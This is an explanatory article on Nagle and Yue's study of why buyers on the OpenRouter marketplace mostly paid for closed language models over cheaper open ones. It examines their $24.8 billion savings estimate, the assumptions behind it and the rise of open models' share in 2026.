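# Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue on why cheaper open AI models are underused

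## What Nagle and Yue measured and what they found

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025) is a working paper by the economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue on the market for large language models, the AI systems that read and write text. Anyone may download and run an open model, while a closed model is available only through its developer or a licensed partner. Nagle and Yue studied a marketplace that sells access to both kinds. In mid-2025, its customers sent about 80% of their usage to closed models, although open models cost a fraction as much and scored nearly as well on standard tests. Nagle and Yue call this "underutilization", by which they mean that buyers used open models less than price and test scores alone would predict. Buyers may still have had good reasons for their choices. Nagle and Yue estimate that buyers passed up $24.8 billion in savings in 2025.

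Nagle is a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies the economic value of open source software, whose code anyone may use and modify. With Manuel Hoffmann and Yanuo Zhou, he estimated that companies would spend 3.5 times more on software if open source did not exist, as Nagle (2025) recounts in *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy*. He is also advising chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which supports open source projects, including PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models. This role gives him an interest in the subject, because the foundation's mission is to promote open source, and companies adopting open AI furthers it. His 2025 article also presents a foundation report commissioned by Meta, which develops the open Llama models. Yue, an assistant professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, studies why firms share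 knowledge from which they do not directly profit.

### How the market works

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that the developer sets during training and that determine what the model writes. Inference means running the trained model to produce output. Sellers charge for inference by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word or part of one, and quote prices per million tokens. Buyers pay one rate for the prompt tokens they send and usually a higher rate for the completion tokens they receive. In November 2025, OpenAI charged $1.25 per million prompt tokens and $10 per million completion tokens for GPT-5, a leading closed model.

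Nagle and Yue count a model as open if anyone may download its weights. This definition is broader than that of the Open Source Initiative, which sets standards for open source licensing and would exclude many of these models because their developers keep the training data secret. The broader definition suits a study of prices because a rival seller needs only the public weights to offer the model.

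Once a model's weights are public, any company with suitable hardware can sell access to it, as inference providers such as Together AI, Groq and Cerebras do. Customers lose little by switching between providers of the same model, so the providers have to compete on price, speed or reliability. The developer of a closed model decides who may sell it and on what terms. Nagle and Yue report that 16 providers on the marketplace they studied offered DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft Azure offered GPT-5. A screenshot in the paper's appendix lists six providers for DeepSeek-V3, which is still more than GPT-5 had. Having more sellers doesn't by itself bring competition to a closed model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had five listings, all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it.

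Competition among providers of open models grew quickly during 2025. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) counted 27 inference providers early in the year and 90 near its end in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, an independent study of the same marketplace. It is harder to establish how much of the low price of open models this competition explains. Across open models, Nagle and Yue found a correlation of −0.23 between the logarithm of a model's price and the number of companies selling it. Prices tended to be lower when more companies sold a model, as economic theory predicts, but the correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation in log prices. Nagle and Yue attribute the gap between open and closed prices mainly to market structure, but they present no figures for what closed models cost to run, so higher running costs could explain some of the gap.

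### The OpenRouter data

The marketplace is OpenRouter, a company that passes requests from software developers to hundreds of models through a single interface. Without such a service, a developer comparing GPT-5 with DeepSeek-V3 would have to open an account and write connection code for each. OpenRouter charges a 5.5% fee on the credit customers buy and passes on the providers' prices unchanged, so it has a commercial reason to keep its price lists current. Nagle and Yue estimate that it handles just under 1% of the market for inference.

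Nagle and Yue collected daily figures from May to September 2025 on how many prompt and completion tokens each model processed, which providers offered it, and what each provider charged. Where several providers sold the same model, they used the lowest price above zero, and they report that their results hold with the median price. They estimated revenue by multiplying prompt and completion tokens by their respective prices. When comparing prices alone, they used the prompt price.

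They take that shortcut because prompts make up most of the traffic. Fradkin's earlier study of OpenRouter, *Demand for LLMs* (2025), also found this, with an average of 734 million prompt tokens per model per day against 55 million completion tokens. But completions cost more per token, so at GPT-5's prices they would account for more than a third of the cost of that traffic.

The two economists took their performance scores from two outside evaluators. Artificial Analysis runs models through standard tests, or benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), LiveCodeBench (competition programming problems) and MMLU Pro (questions from 14 subjects). LM Arena shows visitors answers from two anonymous models, asks them to vote for the better one, and turns the votes into ratings. Each site has its own names for the same model, so to join these scores to the usage figures, Nagle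 and Yue matched the names by software and then checked by hand the matches for the most heavily used quarter of OpenRouter's models.

### What the data leave out

OpenRouter's data do not cover people who use ChatGPT or another chatbot by subscription, companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, or anyone who runs an open model on their own machines. Nagle and Yue also exclude fine-tuned models, which a user has trained further for a particular task. Fradkin found that the remaining traffic came disproportionately from programming tools and from apps in which users chat with invented characters. More than half of it comes from outside the United States, according to Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) in *State of AI*, a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

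Nagle and Yue argue that this selection makes their finding stronger. People who sign up for OpenRouter have chosen a service whose main attraction is easy switching between models, so they are probably readier than most buyers to try an open one. If even they send four-fifths of their tokens to closed models, the rest of the market presumably sends more. Nagle repeats the point in an article for MIT's business school, Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*

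This is plausible for companies that buy inference by the token, but less convincing for AI use as a whole. Organisations that run open models on their own hardware don't appear in the data, and they may well be the heaviest users of open models. Nagle and Yue acknowledge the omission, but reply that organisations with strong security concerns also buy closed models by direct contract, so the data leave out some closed use as well.

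The two omissions bias the estimate in opposite directions, but they need not cancel. Open models had 20.67% of OpenRouter's tokens, or about 26 open tokens for every 100 closed ones. If the ratio of open to closed tokens is lower outside OpenRouter, the 20.67% figure overstates the open share of the whole market, as Nagle and Yue suppose. If the ratio is higher, because of local use or direct purchases from providers such as Together AI, the figure understates it. Nagle and Yue have not measured that ratio, and they describe a complete count of open model use as nearly impossible.

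Surveys do not show how much open models are used outside OpenRouter. Nagle's article reports that about 63% of companies actively use open models, and that 89% of organisations with any AI have open source AI somewhere in their systems. These figures count organisations rather than tokens, so a bank that runs one small open model to sort its mail and buys everything else from OpenAI would count as a user of open models. Use outside OpenRouter is therefore common, but it may or may not be large, and the claim that OpenRouter gives a conservative picture of the whole market remains an assumption. The missing local use does not cast doubt on the prices, or on the finding that customers who could switch with little effort mostly paid for closed models.

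### Usage, price and performance in mid-2025

The results below describe mid-2025, and usage has since shifted. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) found that open models accounted for 48.4% of OpenRouter's tokens by mid-April 2026.

Open models' weekly share of tokens ranged from 15% to 30% between May and September 2025 and averaged 20.67%. Other studies of the platform found similar or slightly higher shares. Demirer and colleagues found that the open share stayed below 30%, and the weekly averages in Aubakirova and colleagues add up to about 27% for the year to November 2025.

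Open models' share of revenue was far smaller than their share of usage, averaging 4.18% by Nagle and Yue's estimate. In the week of 14 September, customers spent about $2.7 million on Anthropic's models, $831,000 on Google's and $359,000 on OpenAI's. They spent $76,000 on models from DeepSeek, the open developer with the highest revenue. Anthropic received more than 60% of the ten largest developers' revenue that week, so the totals for closed models on OpenRouter depend heavily on one company's customers.

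The low price of open models explains most of the distance between 20.67% of tokens and 4.18% of revenue. Nagle and Yue state that price gap in two ways, which can confuse a reader who meets both. Each rests on a usage-weighted average price,

p̄ = Σ pᵢtᵢ / Σ tᵢ,

where pᵢ is the price of model i and tᵢ the number of tokens it processed, so that a popular model counts for more than a neglected one. Week by week, the average for open models came to 15.66% of the average for closed models. That makes closed models about six times as expensive. For the summer as a whole, the averages were $0.23 per million tokens for open models and $1.86 for closed ones, which is 87% less, or a factor of eight. The likely reason for the difference is that an average of weekly ratios gives a quiet week the same weight as a busy one, while a single average for the season does not; the periods may also differ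 slightly. (Eastwood's article has the percentage the wrong way round, with closed models costing "87% more".)

Demirer and colleagues found a gap of similar size using a different method. They compared open and closed models of equal measured intelligence, and the open ones were about 90% cheaper.

These prices are per token, but a buyer pays for finished work. Models differ in how much text they generate to reach an answer, and a low price per token saves less when a model generates more text. *OckBench* (2025), a benchmark that records token use alongside accuracy, includes an extreme case from a later generation of models. The open DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at its maximum setting, used 83,600 tokens to reach 82.5% accuracy, while the closed GPT-5.4 used 3,200 to reach 82.0%. A 26-fold difference in tokens would more than cancel an 87% discount. Nagle and Yue's price comparison does not adjust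 for such differences, though this ratio should not be applied to the models of 2025.

On performance, they found that open models averaged 89.6% of the closed models' score on GPQA, again weighting each model by its use. That ratio understates the difference in errors. If closed models answer about 68% of the questions correctly, roughly their level in the paper's simulations for that summer, open models answer about 61% correctly. Out of a hundred questions, the open models would get 39 wrong and the closed models 32. A buyer might tolerate seven more errors per hundred in a first draft but not in a program that runs unattended.

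Weighting by use reflects the models people chose, which were not always the best available, so Nagle and Yue also compared the best open model with the best closed model at each point in time. On GPQA, the best open model trailed by 10.5 percentage points on average, and the gap was widest in April 2024, at 25.7 points. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the gap was less steady. It sometimes jumped to 30 points when a new closed model came out, then narrowed as open developers responded.

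To measure how quickly open models catch up, Nagle and Yue took the best closed model of each week and counted the weeks until an open model matched or beat its score. On GPQA, the average wait was 27 weeks in the first half of 2024, 17 weeks in the second half and 13 weeks in the first half of 2025. They attribute the recent acceleration to heavier investment by Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and to Meta's continued releases.

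The direction of this trend is fairly clear, but the last figure may understate how long open models took to catch up. The data stop in September 2025, so the full wait is unknown for any closed model that no open model had matched by then. Leaving such a model out of the average, or including only its wait up to that date, would make the most recent period look faster than it was. Nagle and Yue do not explain how they handled these cases.

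## How the $25 billion estimate is built and how firm it is

Nagle and Yue reached their estimate of $24.8 billion in savings in three steps. They first tested whether open models are used less than their prices and benchmark scores would predict. They then calculated the percentage OpenRouter's customers would have saved by moving to cheaper, higher-scoring open models, and applied it to the whole inference market. The last step is the weakest, and better-supported figures for the size of the market would put the savings nearer $10 billion.

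### Measuring underuse

To measure underuse, Nagle and Yue fitted this regression to models on OpenRouter in July 2025:

log(Tokensₘ) = βP·log(Priceₘ) + βB·Benchmarksₘ + βO·Openₘ + εₘ

The equation relates the tokens that model m processed to its price, its benchmark scores and whether it is open. The term εₘ is the part of usage that these don't explain. Open equals 0.5 for an open model and −0.5 for a closed one, so the coefficient βO is the difference in log usage between an open and a closed model with the same price and scores.

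βO ranged from about −1.0 to −2.1 across versions of the regression. Because usage is in logarithms, a coefficient of −1.0 means that an open model gets e^−1.0, or 37%, of the use of a comparable closed model, which is 63% less. A coefficient of −2.1 means 88% less. With price as the only control, βO was −1.27 in a sample of 264 models. Adding all the benchmarks cut the sample to 82 models, because many lacked scores, and βO was −2.10. The gap also appears in the full sample, so missing scores do not produce it.

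Nagle and Yue stress that this correlation does not show that openness reduces use. Closed models may have stronger brands, more reliable service and more tools built around them, and the regression controls for none of these. It also appears to count every model once, whatever its traffic. If users of open models are spread across many similar ones, each will show low usage even when the total is substantial.

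The result weakens when the regression allows price and benchmark scores to matter differently for open and closed models. With these interaction terms, βO ranged from −0.9 to −1.3 and was no longer statistically significant. In the version that uses Artificial Analysis's benchmarks, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 90% less use of open models to more than 40% more. Some loss of precision is unsurprising, because βO now describes only a model with average scores and a price of $1 per million tokens, and the samples are small for so many terms. The estimates are still negative, but the size of the gap is very uncertain.

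The $24.8 billion does not depend on this regression. It comes from a direct comparison of prices and scores.

### Dominated models

Nagle and Yue say an open model dominates a closed one if it scores higher on a given benchmark and costs less per token. The result can depend on the benchmark, because an open model may score higher than a closed one on science questions but lower on programming.

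Their main example compares GPT-4.1, a closed model from OpenAI, with Qwen 235B, an open one from Alibaba. Qwen cost $0.18 per million prompt tokens, 91% less than GPT-4.1 at $2.00. Qwen also scored higher on two benchmarks, with 0.75 against 0.67 on GPQA and 0.52 against 0.46 on LiveCodeBench. GPT-4.1 still received orders of magnitude more use.

Six open models account for much of the pattern: DeepSeek's R1 and V3, Qwen 235B, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI makes gpt-oss-120b, and Chinese companies make the rest. These models dominate some of the most popular closed models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. To collect the savings, buyers would therefore mostly have to move from American models to Chinese ones, which some would not consider.

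### Simulating the switch

The simulation covers 14 weeks, from June to August 2025. For each closed model with a benchmark score, Nagle and Yue checked each week whether an open model dominated it. If one did, they reassigned all of the closed model's tokens that week to the open model and multiplied the number of tokens by the difference in price. They left usage of the remaining closed models unchanged.

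Often several open models dominated the same closed one, so Nagle and Yue tried three rules for choosing among them: the highest score, the lowest price, and the best ratio of performance to price. They applied each rule to four benchmarks, which gave 12 results. The table shows how far the average price fell in each.

| Rule | GPQA | LM Arena | LiveCodeBench | MMLU Pro | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
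| Highest score | 61.9% | 68.9% | 76.1% | 57.4% | 66.1% |
| Best value | 68.9% | 70.6% | 80.0% | 65.5% | 71.3% |
| Lowest price | 71.7% | 74.7% | 84.6% | 68.3% | 74.8% |

On average, open models dominated about 92% of closed models, and those closed models accounted for 79% of the tokens used on closed models. Switching from closed to open models cut the average price by 70.7% and raised the average benchmark score by 14.3%.

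Even the most cautious combination cuts the price by more than half, so the choice of rule or benchmark makes little difference to the overall finding. The definition of dominance matters more. Nagle and Yue tested one benchmark at a time, so an open model needed only one higher score to take over all of a closed model's work. If they had required it to score higher on all four, the number of dominated models could only have fallen. But they also ignored open models that scored slightly lower and cost far less, so the simulation leaves out the savings for some buyers who would find those models suitable.

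OpenRouter's customers spent about $49 million over the 14 weeks, or $182 million at an annual rate. Nagle and Yue estimate that they could save $104 million to $146 million a year, or 57.4% to 80.0% of that spending, with a middle case of 70.6%. They describe 80.0% as the top of the range, although their results include 84.6%.

### Scaling up to the whole market

Most of the market lies outside OpenRouter, so the $25 billion estimate depends on how much all buyers spent on inference. Nagle and Yue estimated this spending in three ways. Their preferred figure for 2025, $35.1 billion, starts from a survey by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures of spending on model APIs, which customers' software uses to send requests to a model.

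For the other two estimates, Nagle and Yue calculated OpenRouter's share of a larger total and used it to scale up OpenRouter's revenue. OpenRouter handled 0.43% of the tokens that Google reported for May and June 2025, which implies a market of $42.7 billion. About 0.30% of OpenAI's estimated API revenue came through OpenRouter, which implies $60.4 billion. Nagle and Yue prefer the survey partly because both of these estimates require assumptions about how much of a broader total comes from API use. For OpenAI, they assumed 20% of revenue.

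The headline estimate is then a single multiplication:

$35.1 billion × 70.6% = $24.8 billion.

Combining the three market sizes with the three savings rates gives the full range of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

The multiplication assumes that the rest of the market buys the same mix of models as OpenRouter's customers. Anthropic took more than 60% of the ten largest developers' revenue on OpenRouter in one September week, but Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) estimated its share of enterprise spending on language models at 40% in Menlo Ventures' year-end report, *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*. If other buyers already use cheaper closed models, switching to open models would save them less than 70.6%. OpenRouter's customers may also be unusually willing to use open models, but correcting for that would barely change the savings rate, because open models bring in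 only about 4% of the platform's revenue.

### How large the market was

In its mid-year report, Menlo Ventures (2025) put spending on model APIs at $3.5 billion in 2024 and $8.4 billion in mid-2025. Nagle and Yue took the second figure as spending in the first half of 2025 and had to project the second half. They assumed that the rate of spending followed an exponential curve,

f(t) = Ae^(kt),

where t is the number of years since the start of 2024. The curve matches both totals when A is about 0.896 and k about 2.304, which means that spending grows tenfold in a year. It gives $26.7 billion for the second half of 2025 alone, so about three-quarters of the $35.1 billion is projection.

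By the end of December, the same curve reaches an annual rate of about $90 billion. Actual revenue was far lower. Dubach (2026), in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $20 billion at the end of 2025 and Anthropic's at about $9 billion. Other companies that sell inference would have needed about $60 billion between them to make up the difference.

In the paper's appendix, Nagle and Yue fit two slower-growing curves to the same totals. A straight line gives a 2025 market of $21.2 billion, and a power law gives $24.9 billion. They do not calculate the savings for either, but savings of 70.6% would be about $15.0 billion and $17.6 billion.

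They also did not scale up the Menlo Ventures figure as they did the Google and OpenAI figures. They put OpenRouter's share of it at 1.06%, and dividing $182 million by that share gives a market of about $17.2 billion and savings of $12.1 billion. That market estimate is double the half-year figure (given as $8.6 billion in that part of the paper), so it is too low if spending was still growing.

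The $8.4 billion may have been misread as a half-year total when it was an annual rate. Menlo Ventures wrote that spending rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in six months, without saying which it meant. The accompanying press release, Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025), supports both readings. A chart caption refers to spending "in the first six months of 2025", which suggests a half-year total, while the text describes a rise from $3.5 billion in November 2024 to $8.4 billion by mid-2025, which suggests an annual rate.

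Anthropic's revenue fits better if the $8.4 billion is an annual rate than if it is a half-year total. The survey gave Anthropic 32% of enterprise usage, and 32% of $8.4 billion is about $2.7 billion. But Anthropic's entire revenue for the first half of 2025 was $1.16 billion, according to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Its second-quarter revenue was $787 million (Fortune, 2026), or about $3.1 billion a year, which is much closer to $2.7 billion. The check is rough, because a share of usage is not a share of spending, and some sales through cloud companies may not appear in Anthropic's revenue. Still, Anthropic's models are expensive, so its share of spending was probably above 32%, which would widen the mismatch with the half-year reading.

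If $8.4 billion was the annual rate in the middle of 2025, an exponential curve through that point and the 2024 total gives a market of about $8.7 billion for the year. The savings would then be about $6.1 billion.

The year-end report supports the same conclusion. Tully and colleagues put 2025 spending on model APIs at $12.5 billion, which implies savings of about $8.8 billion. Nagle and Yue could not have used this figure because it came out three weeks after the date on their draft. If buyers had already spent $8.4 billion by June, only $4.1 billion would remain for the second half of the year, even though the market was growing fast.

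The two Menlo Ventures reports differ somewhat in coverage, however. The mid-year survey covered 150 technical decision-makers at startups and large enterprises, and its market figure excludes products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code. The year-end survey covered 495 decision-makers at American enterprises, and Tully and colleagues combined the responses with public information about sellers. They excluded "inference and model serving" by cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services and by Fireworks, an inference provider. The $12.5 billion may therefore miss some purchases through those companies and some spending outside the United States.

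According to Dubach, the research firm Gartner forecast worldwide spending of $14.2 billion on generative AI models in 2025. That would imply savings of about $10.0 billion.

The table lists these market sizes. The first three savings figures are Nagle and Yue's. The others are not in their paper and were calculated by multiplying each market size by their middle savings rate of 70.6%.

| Basis for the size of the 2025 market | Market | Savings |
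|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI's API revenue | $60.4 billion | $42.6 billion |
| Google's token count | $42.7 billion | $30.2 billion |
| Mid-year survey, exponential growth | $35.1 billion | $24.8 billion |
| Mid-year survey, power-law growth | $24.9 billion | $17.6 billion |
| Mid-year survey, linear growth | $21.2 billion | $15.0 billion |
| Mid-year survey, scaled by OpenRouter's share | $17.2 billion | $12.1 billion |
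| Gartner's forecast for generative AI models | $14.2 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Year-end estimate from Menlo Ventures | $12.5 billion | $8.8 billion |
| Mid-year survey, read as an annual rate | $8.7 billion | $6.1 billion |

The lower figures deserve more weight because they do not require spending to grow tenfold in a year and they fit better with what Anthropic earned. Menlo Ventures discloses that it invests in both Anthropic and OpenRouter, and it stands to gain if people believe the market is large and growing quickly. Even so, its year-end estimate is little more than a third of the figure that Nagle and Yue derived from its mid-year estimate.

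### Costs and price changes outside the estimate

The estimate also leaves out the cost of switching. A company that moves to another model may have to rewrite its prompts, test the results and change its software. In the Qwen example, the $1,820 saved on a billion tokens would pay for only a few days of a programmer's time. A company using a billion tokens every day would save about $664,000 a year and could recover the same switching cost within days. The estimate includes both small and large savings, although only the large ones clearly justify the work of switching.

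Nagle and Yue also assumed that an open model would use the same number of tokens as the closed model it replaced. At a 70.6% discount, the saving disappears if the open model needs 3.4 times as many. *OckBench* reports differences in token use of up to 26-fold.

Some sellers also charge less for repeated prompt text, such as files that programming tools often resend. The paper prices all prompt tokens at the listed rate and does not mention these discounts. If buyers of closed models received larger discounts than they would have on open ones, the true price gap was smaller.

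Prices would probably change if buyers switched in large numbers. Moving 79% of closed tokens would roughly quadruple the traffic to open models on OpenRouter. A shift of that size across the whole market could strain the supply of hardware and raise the price of open models. Closed developers might also cut their prices to keep customers. Buyers would still save money then, but many would do so while staying with closed models.

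Nagle and Yue describe the remaining $24.8 billion, or $10 billion, as the implicit value that buyers place on things other than price and benchmark scores. If buyers know what they are choosing, it is a premium they willingly pay for those things. It is a loss only to the extent that they are mistaken or poorly informed.

### What open models already save

Nagle and Yue also ran the calculation in reverse, estimating what users of open models would pay if those models did not exist and they had to switch to the cheapest closed model with an equal or better score. Nagle's earlier valuation of open source software used a similar method.

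On OpenRouter, the extra cost was 1.0% to 3.5% of total revenue. The same share of the $35.1 billion market is $350 million to $1.23 billion a year, at most a twentieth of the $24.8 billion in unrealized savings. If the market were $12.5 billion, the extra cost would be about $125 million to $440 million.

The figure is small partly because open models have few users, and partly because many open models have closed alternatives, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite series, that are cheaper than the most popular closed models. The calculation may understate what open models are worth, since it holds closed prices fixed, and closed developers might charge more without open competition. It also omits the value of open models for fine-tuning and further research.

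Cheap closed models also complicate the main estimate. Nagle and Yue concede that some buyers could save money by moving to a newer closed model that is both better and cheaper than the one they use. For those buyers, part of the saving comes from giving up an outdated or overpriced model, whether or not the replacement is open. Nagle and Yue do not report how much of the $24.8 billion buyers could save this way, so the share that depends on open models is unknown.

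## Why buyers kept choosing closed models

Nagle and Yue list ten possible reasons why buyers paid more for closed models. Six are preferences that price and benchmark data don't show. The other four are information frictions, meaning ignorance, habit or mistaken beliefs that keep buyers from options they would prefer if they were well informed. A bank that pays extra for a closed model because it makes fewer expensive mistakes is getting a benefit for the extra money. If the bank pays extra only because nobody there has heard of a cheaper model that would do the job, better information could save it that money.

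| Group | Explanation | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Benchmark mismeasurement | Closed models may be better in ways that tests miss, such as safety, style or inventing fewer facts |
| | Switching costs | Companies have built prompts and workflows around one model |
| | Liability | Buyers can hold an established seller responsible if something goes wrong |
| | Diversification | Systems that route requests among models benefit from access to several model families |
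| | Security | Buyers fear that a foreign model or an unfamiliar provider will leak data |
| | Experimentation | Companies use open models for development or late cost-cutting, not for a product's first version |
| Information frictions | Inattention | Buyers don't know about newer, cheaper models |
| | Brand and caution | Organisations favour famous vendors because the choice is easy to defend |
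| | Misconceptions about open models | Buyers think that using one exposes their data |
| | Misconceptions about foreign models | Buyers confuse where a model comes from with where it runs |

Nagle and Yue do not estimate how much each reason contributes, and they say they cannot separate the reasons with their data. Several could be either preferences or misconceptions. Fear of data leaks, for example, is a misconception only if the risk isn't real. An employee who picks OpenAI because nobody will blame them for it may be acting sensibly, even though their employer pays more as a result. Diversification explains little, since a company that wants access to many models has a reason to buy open ones too.

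### Quality that benchmarks miss

Nagle and Yue consider it one of the most likely explanations that benchmarks mismeasure the models. Most benchmarks consist of short problems with answers that software can check, while a company's work may involve long documents, vague instructions and dozens of steps. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has trained open models, argues that closed models are more robust than their benchmark scores suggest. A robust model keeps working when a task differs from the ones its developers tested.

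*Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) supports Lambert's argument, because closed models did better on it than open models that had equal scores on other benchmarks. But on the *CTI-REALM* (2026) benchmark, open models matched closed ones for far less money. The quality gap can be large on one task and absent on another, so a buyer cannot infer from equal scores on a public benchmark that two models will do equally well on the buyer's own work.

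The search for dominated models makes this problem worse, because every benchmark score includes some luck. A researcher who looks through many open models for any that beat a closed one on a single test will tend to pick models that were lucky on that test, and they will probably do somewhat worse elsewhere. Style is a less convincing explanation, because LM Arena's voters respond at least partly to style, and the simulated savings were about as large with its ratings as with the other benchmarks.

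A small difference in quality can justify a large difference in price. Moving a task with 10,000 prompt tokens from GPT-4.1 to Qwen 235B would save about 1.8 cents at their 2025 prices. If each failure costs $5 of an employee's time, one extra failure in every 275 tasks would cancel the saving. The buyer could keep nearly all of the saving on work that nobody needs to check, such as sorting a large archive by topic.

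Buyers seem to choose different models for different kinds of work. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers mostly used models close to the best available, while people using AI for role-play or translation chose considerably less capable ones. We would expect less of this variation if buyers simply picked the most famous model.

### Switching costs and habit

Companies rarely changed vendor in 2025. In Menlo Ventures' mid-year survey, 66% of respondents had upgraded to a newer model from their existing provider, 23% had not switched models, and 11% had moved to another vendor. General inattention to new models seems unlikely, since two-thirds had adopted one, but they may have looked only at what their current vendor offered. The survey cannot show whether companies stayed because moving was expensive or difficult, because they were satisfied, or out of habit.

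Demirer and colleagues found a similar concentration in records of actual use. In any given month, more than half of firms used a single model. The share using several rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of these firms sent over 90% of their usage to one model. Demirer and colleagues conclude that firms were trying out other models rather than assigning different tasks to each. Their firm-level data come from Microsoft Azure, so a company that also bought from Anthropic directly could appear to rely on one model more than it did.

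The leading models on OpenRouter changed quickly. The ten most popular models in late 2025 had only 20% of the market four months earlier, and none had existed ten months earlier. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point in the year. New customers could account for some of this turnover, but it suggests many users followed new releases and could change vendors. Moving from one closed vendor to another takes much the same work as moving to an open model, so switching costs alone cannot explain why customers would do only the former.

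When Anthropic released a new Sonnet model, most of that model's traffic came from earlier Sonnets and little came from other companies' models. This pattern could have arisen because Anthropic's customers valued something they could not get elsewhere, or because they had tuned their prompts and software to Sonnet.

### How buyers respond to price

Economists measure price sensitivity by elasticity, the percentage change in quantity bought divided by the percentage change in price. An elasticity of one (ignoring the minus sign) means a 10% price cut raises usage by about 10%.

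Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity just above one, but Aubakirova and colleagues, who studied 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found demand nearly insensitive to price. The two studies made different comparisons. Aubakirova and colleagues compared use across models, and expensive models are often better. If a good model at $2 and a mediocre one at $0.20 are used equally, price appears not to matter, even if raising either model's price would reduce its use.

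Demirer and colleagues avoid much of this problem by tracking daily price changes among companies that sell the same model. When one provider of DeepSeek-V3 cuts its price, the model's quality stays the same, so any rise in that provider's traffic is more likely to be a response to the price. They caution that providers may still change prices for reasons related to demand.

An elasticity just above one is low for this comparison, since customers can easily change provider. Some customers may care more about speed or reliability, and many may not check prices every day. Neither study measures how many users of closed models would eventually move to open ones if the price gap widened. A weak response to price also fits both groups of explanations, because neither satisfied nor inattentive buyers would react much.

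### Misconceptions about open and foreign models

Nagle and Yue report meeting organisations that believed using an open model would expose their private data to competitors. Others feared that foreign agents could intercept their queries to a foreign-trained model even when it ran on local machines.

Both beliefs confuse the model with the company that runs it. A user's prompts go to whoever operates the hardware. DeepSeek therefore receives prompts from customers of its own service, but not from companies that run DeepSeek-V3 on their own servers or buy access from an American provider. Local hosting does not remove every concern about a foreign model, since its training could still affect its answers or the code it writes.

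The evidence that these beliefs are common is anecdotal. Nagle and Yue say it comes from conversations with organisations adopting AI, and they don't say how many buyers hold such beliefs or how much those buyers spend. OpenRouter's customers are also less likely to have these misconceptions, since they are mostly software developers and can see which company hosts each model. The misconceptions may therefore explain more about how large companies behave outside the platform than about the behaviour Nagle and Yue observed.

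### Open models' growing share in 2026

Use of open models rose sharply in 2026, which offers a rough test of these explanations. In August, open models accounted for 58% of AI use by OpenRouter's American customers, up from 10% a year earlier, according to the New York Times article *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI* (Tan, 2026). Because these figures cover only American customers, they are not directly comparable with the 20.67% that Nagle and Yue found for all customers in mid-2025.

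In *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces*, Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues (2026) announced a partnership between OpenRouter and Hugging Face, the main online library of open models. SnipVote's *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (2026), a page of AI-written summaries of the announcement, gives a later figure for all of OpenRouter, with open models' share of tokens rising from 26.8% to 71.7% in a year. OpenRouter and Hugging Face both benefit from interest in open models.

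Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a similar service and publishes estimates of spending as well as tokens. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers the months to July. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports the August figures, and heise online's *Vercel-Index* (October 2026) reports a token share above 70%.

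| Whose usage | Period | Open share of tokens | Open share of spending | Source |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Vercel customers | April 2026 | 11% | under 4% | Vercel |
| Vercel customers | June 2026 | 29% | under 4% | Vercel |
| Vercel customers | July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% | Vercel |
| Vercel customers | August 2026 | 56% | 14% | Vaughan-Nichols |
| Vercel customers | Reported October 2026 | over 70% | not given | heise online |
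| OpenRouter, US customers | August 2026 | 58% | not given | Tan |
| OpenRouter, all customers | Reported November 2026 | 71.7% | not given | SnipVote |

Vercel estimates spending by valuing tokens at developers' list prices. Its July figures for open models count only those from four Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, so they leave out open models from Meta and others.

A few heavy users can greatly raise open models' share of tokens. In June, when open models had 29% of Vercel's tokens, only about one in eight of its enterprise customers ran one in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). The shift looks even smaller at Ramp, a company that handles business spending, where 6.1% of AI-buying customers paid a platform that serves open models in July, up from 4.5% in January, according to Nolan's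 *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). Ramp's economist saw no sign that this had reduced spending on OpenAI or Anthropic. Ramp's count may miss companies that run open models on their own servers.

Use of OpenRouter is growing so fast that open models could also gain share without any customer abandoning a closed one. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the platform handled 210 trillion tokens in one week of November 2026, about twice what Demirer and colleagues recorded for nearly all of 2025.

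Some customers did switch, however. On Vercel's service, Google's share of tokens fell from 24.0% to 10.7% in July while total volume grew by 59%, so Google's own volume must have dropped by about 29%. Most of the share it lost went to DeepSeek. Anthropic's share fell by two percentage points, but its volume grew by about half.

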